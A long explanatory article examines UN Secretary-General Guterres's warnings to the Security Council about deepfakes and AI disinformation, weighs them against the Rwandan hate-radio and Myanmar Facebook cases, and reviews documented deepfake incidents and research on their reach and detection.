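# Guterres's warnings to the UN Security Council about deepfakes, conflict and diplomatic crises

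## What has Guterres told the Security Council about deepfakes?

António Guterres has been Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017. In four speeches to the Security Council between July 2023 and November 2026, he warned that artificial intelligence makes it easy to produce convincing falsehoods, which could divide societies, provoke violence and cause crises between governments. Each warning takes up a few sentences in a speech that is mostly about weapons and who should govern AI. The wording changed a good deal between speeches, and what counts as evidence for or against the warnings depends on which version is being assessed.

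A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video that somebody has made or altered with AI to show words or acts that never happened, such as a cloned voice of a defence minister ordering an attack. Disinformation is false content that people spread to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. The same clip can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when a viewer who believes it passes it on. Much disinformation involves no deepfake, and is often just a written rumour or an old photograph with a false caption. Information integrity is the UN's term for an information environment in which accurate, reliable information is available and speech is free.

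### The office and the meetings

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He runs the Secretariat, sends mediators to conflicts and, under Article 99, may bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. He has no vote there, cannot bind a state or a company, and depends on member states for money and troops, so his warnings can work only by persuasion. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026), a report on Guterres's last address to the General Assembly, describes a decade in which he tried to make the UN a mediator in wars and a forum for governing new technology "even as major powers increasingly bypassed the organisation".

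His second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of early December his successor is still unknown. The Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, which makes the appointment. A candidate needs at least nine votes in the Council and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In that poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade body, led with 11 votes of encouragement and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The UN has not said what happens if no successor is appointed in time. Some diplomats speculate that an under-secretary-general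 could act as caretaker.

The Council has 15 members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members with vetoes, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency passes to a different member each month. Wars and UN missions fill most of the calendar, but the presiding country usually adds a thematic meeting, on a general subject rather than one country or conflict. That country proposes the subject, circulates a short paper setting out questions, invites outside experts and often sends a minister or head of state to chair the meeting. The meeting can take place under a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any subject. The 2025 debate on AI was held under this item, according to *Technologies*, a page from Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's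 work.

Guterres gave all four speeches at meetings of this kind. Britain convened the first, the United States the second and the Republic of Korea the third. The fourth took place during Latvia's presidency of the Council. The hosts attached some importance to the meetings. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired the one in 2024, and President Lee Jae Myung of Korea chaired the one in 2025.

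Thematic meetings mostly produce speeches. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists repeated Council debates on AI, several statements and an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about its practical uses. It concludes that the Council remains "institutionally unwired" to address either the risks or the opportunities. In one small change since then, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), an informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026, six days before Guterres gave the last of the four speeches.

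### The four speeches

Guterres (2023) opened the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, with *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, "could be a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech" and might contribute to "polarization and instability on a vast scale". He mentioned deepfakes in a single sentence, as one example of the new tools that AI has made possible, and said that they "could have serious implications" for peace if nobody kept them in check.

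Those two sentences come to 58 words in a speech of about 1,540, or roughly 4 per cent. Guterres then drew a comparison with social media and moved on to malfunctioning systems, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. More than half of the speech was about how to govern AI. He named no incident involving a deepfake, and he did not say how one would do damage or what the "serious implications" would be.

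Guterres was more specific in his second speech, on 19 December 2024. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that AI creates realistic content that can spread instantly, "making truth indistinguishable from outright lies", and that deepfakes "could trigger diplomatic crises, incite unrest and undermine the very foundations of societies". This was the first of the four speeches to mention crises between governments and to use the term "information integrity".

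The passage on deepfakes takes up 39 of about 1,040 words, again about 4 per cent. It comes just before the middle of the speech, where Guterres turned from weapons to what he called "the other risks to peace and security". The next two sentences, on the energy, water and minerals that data centres consume, are almost as long. He ranked other risks higher, using "most critically" for the loss of human control over the use of force and "particularly alarming" for the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Again he gave no example of a deepfake that had caused a crisis.

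Two scientists spoke straight after Guterres. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation overblown. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University did not go that far, but she listed disinformation among the risks and said "much remains to be understood about their scale and impact". That was a fair description of the Secretary-General's claim in 2024, since he was making a forecast and cited no case to support it.

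In his third speech, on 24 September 2025, Guterres warned that the power to fake or doctor recordings puts information integrity at risk, "fuels polarisation and can trigger diplomatic crises", as Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, an article for the UN's news service. He had previously said "could" rather than "can". He listed this danger alongside AI-enabled targeting and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Protecting information integrity was now third among the four priorities he put to governments, after human control over force and coherent regulation and ahead of helping poorer countries to catch up.

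Listeners could easily have missed Guterres's warning about fabricated recordings. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, spends three paragraphs on his speech and reduces the warning to a mention of "threats to information integrity". Those paragraphs don't mention diplomatic crises, and the word "deepfake" appears nowhere in the summary. It covers more than twenty speakers, most of whom talked about weapons, regulation and unequal access to the technology.

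The fourth speech, on 24 November 2026, opened a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres named three risks: AI on the battlefield, falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race among companies and states. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that AI "has turbocharged the spread of falsehoods" and that these have already fuelled polarisation, undermined trust in institutions and political processes, and weakened social cohesion. He also said, "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace," a point he had not made in 2023 or 2024.

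Other reporters focused on different parts of what he said. Arcia (2026), in *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*, a report for the Cuban agency Prensa Latina, says he warned that a manipulated voice message or video can derail a peace process or incite violence. Deeb (2026), in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, written for the Syrian state agency, notes his concern about disinformation that attacks women and tries to silence female politicians, peacebuilders and leaders. Neither Xinhua nor Arcia reports him using the word "deepfake", so it is unclear whether he did. A manipulated voice message may be a deepfake or a genuine recording edited with ordinary software.

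Guterres's remarks about falsehoods take up about a tenth of Xinhua's report, which is at best a rough guide to the speech. Nearly half of those remarks are about what to do, so the warning itself takes up about 5 per cent of the report, close to its share in 2023 and 2024. The warning came earlier in the speech than before but did not take up much more of it.

### How the wording hardened

Guterres's wording becomes more confident across these statements. He says that deepfakes "could" have implications, then that they "could" trigger crises, then that fabricated recordings "can" trigger them, and then that falsehoods "have already" done harm. The change from "could" to "can" may mean little, since both describe a possibility and a speechwriter might swap them without thinking. The change to "have already" is more significant because it makes a claim about the past, which people can check.

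But Guterres's subject changed too. He spoke of deepfakes in 2023 and 2024, of the ability to fabricate and manipulate audio and video in 2025, and of AI-driven falsehoods in 2026. His most confident statement is about this last and broadest category, which includes written posts, fake accounts and anything else that AI helps to produce or spread. The harm is also different. In 2026 he reportedly described polarisation and loss of trust as harms that had already happened, but neither Xinhua nor Arcia has him saying that a fake had caused a crisis between governments, or even repeating that one could. So he was not reporting that his earlier forecast about deepfakes had come true.

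### Three claims inside the warning

The speeches contain at least three separate claims, and he did not make all of them every time.

| Claim | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 (press reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fake may set off a crisis between governments | Not made | Deepfakes "could trigger diplomatic crises" | Fabricated audio and video "can trigger" them | Not reported |
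| AI falsehoods may stir violence or division within a society | Could contribute to polarisation and instability | Deepfakes could "incite unrest" | Fabrication "fuels polarisation" | Have already fuelled polarisation; a manipulated recording can incite violence |
| The loss of agreed facts may make peace talks fail | Not made | Not made | Not made | Parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace |

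A fake can cause a crisis between governments only if officials believe it, or face a public that believes it, and then act before anyone has checked. These conditions are hard to meet, because governments have embassies and intelligence services, and a foreign ministry can call the other side to ask whether a clip is genuine. The danger is greatest where governments have poor lines of communication or only minutes to respond. Arcia reported that Guterres asked in 2026 for direct channels of communication to prevent miscalculation and escalation. Such channels would help here, although Arcia's account does not link the request to fakes in particular. The claim that a fake can cause a diplomatic crisis is also the easiest to test, because a crisis leaves evidence such as a recalled ambassador or an angry communiqué, and a single well-documented case would be enough to show that it can happen.

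A falsehood could cause violence or division inside a country without fooling any official. Its audience is the public, or one angry part of it, and it can be crude. This makes the second claim more plausible than the first, but it also makes deepfakes less important to it, since a plain-text rumour may have the same effect. The claim is hard to prove because polarisation has many causes, and saying that AI-driven falsehoods have "fuelled" it leaves open whether they added a great deal or almost nothing. The attacks on women in public life that Deeb mentions are easier to study, because one can look for a named target and check whether she withdrew.

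Guterres made the claim about peace talks at a meeting on conflict resolution, and that subject may explain the claim as much as anything he had learned since 2025. The claim covers two mechanisms. First, a manipulated recording released at a bad moment might wreck a negotiation, for example by seeming to catch a commander ordering an attack during a ceasefire. This is close to the claim about governments, with armed groups added. Second, even without a successful fake, a party caught breaking a truce can dismiss genuine footage as a forgery because everyone knows that recordings can be forged. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

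Taken literally, Guterres's sentence about parties who cannot agree on what is real is too strong. Enemies have often signed agreements while still disputing who started the war and who committed which atrocity. But a ceasefire does require them to agree on a narrower set of facts, such as where the line runs, who fired across it last night, and whether the prisoners are alive. Recordings often supply those facts, so a general doubt about recordings would make them harder to agree on.

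## What did the UN learn from hate speech on radio and social media?

When Guterres first warned the Council about AI, in July 2023, he cited social media as a precedent. "Look no further than social media," he said, before describing platforms that companies designed to connect people and that others now use to undermine elections and incite hatred. Read literally, the comparison shows that a tool built for a harmless purpose can do harm that nobody planned. It directly follows a sentence on unforeseen consequences, in which he said that some AI systems could create security risks "by accident", although he had mentioned deepfakes just before that.

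That lesson applies only indirectly to deliberate deception. Someone who fakes a general's voice to start a riot intends the harm, as did many of the people who incited violence on social media. The companies caused harm by accident, because they released a product without working out who would exploit it. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect AI companies to notice abuse late, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the abuse will succeed. The UN's experience of hate speech, which began well before social media, is better evidence on that question.

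### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had launched the previous July, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Its presenters sometimes read out the names and whereabouts of people whom killers then attacked. UN peacekeepers in the country did not stop the genocide. Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping at the time and later became Secretary-General, said in a 2004 speech quoted by The Journalist's Resource that hate media had played an "instrumental role in laying the groundwork for genocide".

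Researchers who have tried to measure the effect have found it smaller than such statements suggest. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random from 15 prisons in 2002. About 85 per cent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none called it the most important reason. Most had joined after an official, a prominent local or a group of violent men recruited them in person. The timing also suggests a smaller effect, since most of the killing took place in April and most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. But the evidence on timing is limited, because only four of the 34 transcripts that Straus analysed definitely come from the first month of the genocide.

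Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used a method that does not depend on what killers remember or admit. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge can block a radio signal to one village while the next has clear reception. He used terrain maps and the specifications of RTLM's two transmitters to estimate how much of each village the station reached, for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. He then related this coverage to the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village, about 509,000 nationwide. He compared villages within the same commune, a small district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depended mostly on where the hills happened to be.

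A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, about 23 percentage points, was associated with a 12 to 13 per cent rise in participation. Nationally, this amounts to about 51,000 people, or 10 per cent of those prosecuted. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 6,000 additional militia members to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages, and suggests that a few local leaders heard the broadcasts and went out to recruit others.

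The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If RTLM won over a small number of leaders who then recruited face to face, the recruits could truthfully say that radio had not led them to kill. Straus found that perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing. He also found that RTLM's likely range poorly matched the places where violence started first, but he had to guess at the range. One of his guesses relied on court testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the two. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the government's broadcasting agency, lists it as ten times as powerful as the other. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus still called the effects "marginal and conditional".

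Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts the 10 per cent figure. He argues that reception in a village is a poor guide to who listened, because Rwandans carried radios to work and gathered in bars or at neighbours' houses. He also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's model with and without the reception data, each time using three quarters of the villages to predict violence in the remaining quarter. The model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent without it. Danning disclosed in the article that he worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group.

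His test is less damaging than it looks. Differences between communes already account for 72 per cent of the variation in reception, so a model that includes the commune performs nearly as well without reception. If people often listened outside their own village, this would usually hide part of a real effect rather than create a false one. However, Danning notes that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data by commune and found no significant link between reception and the level of killing. The 10 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Even half that would mean some 25,000 additional perpetrators, which is a large number even though Straus can reasonably call the effect marginal.

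### Sanctions on incitement

The Security Council came to treat incitement as an act for which it can punish individuals. In November 2004, as civil war resumed in Côte d'Ivoire and local media stirred up hatred of foreigners, it unanimously adopted resolution 1572. In it, the Council demands that the Ivorian authorities stop all broadcasts "inciting hatred, intolerance and violence" (United Nations, 2004). It also requires states to refuse entry to people on its sanctions committee's list and to freeze their assets. One ground for listing is that a person "incites publicly hatred and violence".

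Enforcement was slow. UN News' *Security Council threatens Côte d'Ivoire further over ignored peace pledges* describes the Council repeating its demand while the committee still had no list of names. Meanwhile, the UN mission used its own station, UNOCI FM, to counter the hostile media, according to a progress report by the United Nations (2005). The committee listed its first names in February 2006, including Charles Blé Goudé, a youth leader who had publicly called for violence against foreigners and UN staff.

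Similarly, in April 2014 the UN mission in South Sudan reported that rebels who had captured the town of Bentiu were using local radio to urge men to rape women from another community. The following March, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a sanctions resolution, *Resolution 2206 (2015)* (2015). It condemned the use of media to spread hate speech and incite violence, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) recounts.

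These precedents cover some deepfakes. The Ivorian rule applies to incitement whether or not the content is true, so it would apply to a politician who used a fabricated video to call for killings, but not to someone whose fake misled people without urging them to hate or attack anyone. The committee also needs a name to put on its list, and the person who posts a fabricated clip, unlike a radio presenter, may be impossible to identify.

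### Facebook in Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council had appointed earlier that year reported in 2018 that Facebook was a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". It did not say how much of the violence came from posts, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

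In August 2018, on the day the mission released its findings, Facebook removed the account of the army's commander-in-chief and admitted that it had been too slow to act. In November it published an assessment it had commissioned from a consultancy, and accepted the conclusion that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite offline violence. This admission of negligence does not establish how much violence the posts caused, and no study of Myanmar is as strong as Yanagizawa-Drott's work on Rwanda.

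Myanmar fits Guterres's remark about social media better than Rwanda does, because Facebook did not intend to help an army expel a minority, but the army used the platform deliberately. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people worked on the army's covert campaign, running fan pages for pop stars and other accounts that hid their origin. In 2017 they warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and sent Muslims warnings about Buddhists. This was disinformation in the strict sense, intended to frighten two communities that already feared each other, and it required only text messages.

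### From hate speech to AI

Guterres launched the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech in June 2019. In the foreword he described hate speech as a precursor to atrocities "from Rwanda to Bosnia to Cambodia". The plan commits UN bodies to monitor hate speech, address its causes, support victims and work with technology companies, but it does not bind governments. The UN also said that the main answer to hate speech should be more speech, and distinguished hate speech in general from incitement, which international law requires states to prohibit. The strategy mainly addresses attacks on people for who they are, and covers false content much less.

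The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2686 in June 2023, five weeks before Guterres's first AI speech. Britain, which convened the July debate where he spoke, had drafted the resolution with the United Arab Emirates. The Council expressed concern about violence fuelled by hate speech, misinformation and disinformation, and recognised that hate speech and extremism can contribute to the outbreak of conflict. Security Council Report notes that some members voted for the resolution with misgivings. France found it too weak on freedom of expression. Switzerland objected that the word "extremism", without "violent" in front of it, could be used against people exercising their right to speak.

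In the same resolution the Council condemned disinformation against UN peacekeepers, who had already faced it. In December 2022 a disinformation campaign in Lebanon preceded an attack on a UN patrol at Aqibiyah, in the south, that killed one peacekeeper and injured three. Security Council Report notes this sequence but does not claim that the campaign caused the attack, and armed groups and residents in southern Lebanon have had other reasons to resent UN patrols. In 2024 surveys, 44 per cent of personnel in the four largest missions reported growth in harmful content, though this measures what staff noticed, not the amount of content.

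The UN has responded by monitoring what people say about its missions. One of its tools, Unite Wave, analyses FM radio in dozens of local languages, which suggests that the UN is still concerned about radio. The Security Council also, in some mandates agreed in 2025, replaced "misinformation and disinformation" with "false and falsified information", which more clearly covers doctored recordings.

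AI formally entered this discussion on 19 December 2023, when the United Arab Emirates and Albania convened an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Council members that takes no decisions. Kenya had convened one in 2021 on hate speech and social media, to bring Council members together with companies including Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. The concept note for the 2023 meeting, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the Permanent Missions of the United Arab Emirates and Albania, grouped hate speech, disinformation and misinformation together as matters of international peace and security. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023) lists Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, among the expected speakers.

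Sharaf, the Emirati minister who co-chaired the meeting, noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, a figure Guterres had used in July. The Albanian government (2023) warned of damage to social cohesion and even violence, but said that AI could also flag hate speech as people post it.

### How far the comparison goes

Hate campaigns work by repetition. RTLM had been broadcasting for nine months in a country already at war when the genocide began, and Myanmar's army ran its Facebook operation for years. RTLM deceived its listeners, but Yanagizawa-Drott points out that it also correctly told them that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis and might treat those who refused as traitors. The voices on RTLM were real, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have done almost nothing about it.

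A forged recording could imitate that kind of signal, for instance by having a president appear to order attacks on a minority. The president could deny it within hours, though, whereas the Rwandan authorities kept confirming the message with roadblocks and militias. A fake therefore seems most dangerous where organised groups are ready for violence and need only a pretext, or where the authorities prefer not to deny it. With AI, a long campaign like the one in Myanmar, which reportedly occupied up to 700 people, would need far fewer people today, although it would still need an audience.

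This history supports a limited version of Guterres's claim that AI falsehoods may stir violence within a society. Propaganda can add to violence where a conflict already exists, and even a small proportional effect can mean thousands of perpetrators. But the evidence concerns hate speech and rumour rather than deepfakes in particular. It is also of little use for judging polarisation in peaceful countries, which neither Rwandan study measured. There is only weak support for the claim about peace talks, since people who distrust UN peacekeepers may also reject their reports about a ceasefire.

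This history offers no support for Guterres's claim about diplomatic crises. RTLM and the Facebook campaign influenced the public over months or years, whereas a deepfake meant to cause a diplomatic crisis has to succeed before officials can check it. Forged documents and hoax calls to ministers are closer precedents.

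## Has a deepfake ever started a conflict or a diplomatic crisis?

No deepfake has demonstrably started a war or broken relations between two governments. The nearest case is a fake news report of a coup in France, which led an African head of state to contact President Emmanuel Macron in December 2025. A year later, a forged typed transcript, not a deepfake, caused a diplomatic row between Russia on one side and Britain and France on the other. The people who wrote it may have been working for the government that protested.

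### Four steps

For a fake to cause a crisis between governments, someone has to make it, it has to spread, a person with power has to believe it, and that person has to act before a correction arrives. AI has made the first step very easy. It helps less with the others, although a realistic fake is easier to believe. Suppose, with invented odds, that one fake in ten spread, one in ten of those fooled an official, and one in ten of those officials acted in time. Only one fake in a thousand would succeed, but someone who could easily make thousands could still expect a few to work.

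The French video completed three of the steps. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made it with AI techniques he had learnt online, according to News Central TV's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. In it, a reporter for an invented channel, "Live 24", announced Macron's overthrow in front of a lit-up Eiffel Tower, with police lights flashing and a helicopter overhead (Misbar, 2025). The video appeared on TikTok on 9 December, moved to Facebook and drew more than 12 million views. It had more than 16 million views by the time the teenager took it down himself, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*.

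Heise's *Fake news about coup* quotes a direct message that an African head of state sent Macron on Facebook on Sunday 14 December: "what is going on with you? I am very worried." The matter escalated no further because the leader first asked Macron, who had supposedly been overthrown. Macron said he laughed at first, but became angry when Facebook would not remove the video.

The clip came closer to causing harm than this suggests. It had been online for five days, and a serving president had still not seen a correction. It did no harm largely because a coup in France doesn't require a foreign leader to act urgently. A fake attack on his own country would have put him under more pressure to respond quickly.

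### Fakes of leaders and officials

The best-known wartime deepfake failed because hardly anyone believed it. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a false surrender message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. A deepfake video also circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky posted a genuine reply the same day, and no reports emerged of units surrendering.

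Similar fakes continue to appear. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The tools had improved greatly in four years, but the two lawmakers had no authority to order the army to stop fighting.

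An audio clip from April 2024 came closer to what Guterres described. In it, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr appeared to order his armed forces to act against a foreign country, at a time when Philippine and Chinese vessels were confronting each other in the South China Sea. His communications office said the audio was a deepfake and no such order existed, and China took no visible action. Eight months later, Guterres told the Council that deepfakes could trigger diplomatic crises. He could have cited the clip, although it would have been an example of a quick denial working.

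In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. The State Department warned its diplomats in July, and a US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The method is still worrying because a private message only has to reach one minister, and no fact-checker will see it. A minister who was fooled would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record may miss some partial successes.

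### Fakes in wars

During the fighting between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan in May 2025, someone altered footage of an old press conference so that Pakistan's army spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that the clip had drawn nearly 700,000 views on X and that several Indian news outlets had treated it as real. But an enemy's admission of losses gave India little reason to escalate, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

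Fake videos drew much larger audiences a month later, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most-viewed fakes had more than 100 million views between them. Factnameh, a group of Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada, called the Israel–Iran fighting of 2024–2025 the first major conflict in which generative AI played a central part in shaping perceptions, in its paper *The First AI War*.

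The numbers rose again after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) counted more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated pro-Iranian content in the first week, with over 145 million views, about 72 per cent of them on TikTok. Cyabra sells disinformation-detection services, so it has an interest in large numbers, and its count does not separate AI fakes from other manipulated material. *Fake satellite imagery and AI war clips reach hundreds of millions* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a fake that showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai in flames. A fake showing an attack on a third country might widen a war, but the Emirati government could check this one by looking at the tower.

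Much of the false material did not need AI. In *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, Factnameh traced one clip of a panicking crowd, supposedly running from Iranian missiles, to a false terrorism alarm in Tel Aviv in April 2025. In October 2026 a video of "US strikes on Iran" combined old clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fabricated ones, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026).

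In each of these wars, the fakes appeared after the fighting had started. Their makers wanted to exaggerate successes, weaken support for the other side or earn advertising money. A researcher at Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that Iran hoped to erode American public support and outlast President Trump's willingness to fight. If that worked, fakes could affect how long a war lasts. Guterres has not claimed this, and it would be very hard to measure.

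### Crises that needed no deepfake

On 1 December 2026, an anonymous user of the blogging site Medium published a supposed transcript of a call between Macron and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. In it, the two men agree that the war in Ukraine should continue until 2029 and discuss blockading Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. The blog had no earlier posts and few followers, and the text reportedly contained several grammatical errors, according to Associated Press' *Russia summons UK and French ambassadors over alleged Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026). Once Russian media took it up, more than 1,900 posts about it appeared on Telegram within three hours, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news digest *Фейкова стенограма Макрона й Бернема* (2026).

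Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors on 3 December. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, insisted the transcript was authentic but gave no evidence, as AFP's *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026) reports. France then summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. A week earlier, a Russian foreign ministry official had warned the West that making deepfakes of Lavrov could have serious consequences, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД предупредили Запад о последствиях создания дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* (2026).

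The forgery seems to have gone through all four steps in two days, but probably nobody in the Kremlin believed it. Sources close to the Kremlin attributed the idea to political strategists working for Russia's presidential administration, according to Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026). These sources are anonymous, but their account fits Russia's refusal to accept two flat denials. A government that wants a pretext doesn't need to believe a forgery to use it, so a correction won't stop it.

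The episode also bears on Guterres's claim about peace talks, made nine days earlier. Britain and France want to join the US-led negotiations on Ukraine. After the transcript appeared, Lavrov asked, "Why should we negotiate with them at all then?", according to Dominican Republic Post's *UK, France ambassadors summoned by Russia after ‘fake’ call* (2026). Russia had already opposed a European role, and the forgery gave it an argument for that position.

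A similar incident in Qatar in 2017 had much more serious consequences. On 24 May that year, hackers posted false remarks by the emir on the website of Qatar's state news agency. The remarks were friendly to Iran and Hamas. Qatar said within hours that hackers were responsible, but Saudi and Emirati media kept treating the remarks as real. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021. The Washington Post later reported that US intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack. The Emirates denied this.

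A deepfake of the emir speaking probably would not have changed what the four governments did. They had resented Qatar's foreign policy for years, and the planted text was credible because it appeared on an official site. A video might have convinced more of the public and made Qatar's denial harder to accept, but it would also have given experts a recording to examine for flaws.

Albania cut ties with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack that did real damage and involved no deception about what had happened. Hackers disabled Albanian government services in July. After an investigation in which Microsoft and the FBI helped, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran and on 7 September, nearly eight weeks after the attack, gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. A deepfake would have added almost nothing, except perhaps a false trail for the investigators. Security Council Report notes that many states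 want strong evidence before they publicly blame another state for a cyberattack, because a wrong accusation is damaging. The same caution gives them some protection against fakes, provided they have time to check the evidence.

### Have the predictions been overblown?

Yann LeCun told the Security Council in December 2024 that predictions of a flood of AI disinformation "have clearly been overblown". He was defending open-source models, which his employer, Meta, was giving away, and according to the Council's record he offered no figures. Even if he was right about the volume of disinformation, that would not answer Guterres's warning, because a single fake could in principle cause a diplomatic crisis.

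Other sceptics have made stronger arguments. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that false content was already plentiful before generative AI, and that producing more changes little because its effect is limited by how many people want it and pay attention to it. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. It found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

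In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed 5,750 Americans invented political scandals as video, audio or text. Up to half of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but the same story was about as credible in the other formats. This fits what happened in Qatar and with the Macron transcript, where text was enough. If AI only makes it easier to produce fakes that were already easy to produce, and what is usually missing is an audience or a government that wants to believe them, better fakes should make little difference.

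This argument's weakness is its reliance on evidence from before the tools and the volume grew. The Brookings researcher measured the change using Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. At the time of the 2024 US election, 1.5 per cent of notes mentioned AI. In early 2026 the figure was 7 to 8 per cent, and more than 5,000 notes had mentioned it since the Iran war began. The measure is rough because the search terms included "bot" and "palm", which will have caught some notes unrelated to fabricated images, and because users who write that a video is AI-generated may be wrong. Even so, a roughly fivefold rise is too large to dismiss. LeCun's description was fair for 2024 but is now out of date on volume, although more than nine in ten notes still did not mention AI.

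Evidence on persuasion is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is relevant to Guterres's broad 2026 claim about AI-driven falsehoods, but the experiments tested written conversations, not deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. When it was published in February 2026, a few weeks before the Iran war, it described real-world use for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

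The sceptics' case is weaker on detection. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that were circulating online and found that they scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. An official therefore cannot rely on eyes, ears or a quick scan, and the safeguard is to ask someone who would know, as the African president did.

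### The liar's dividend

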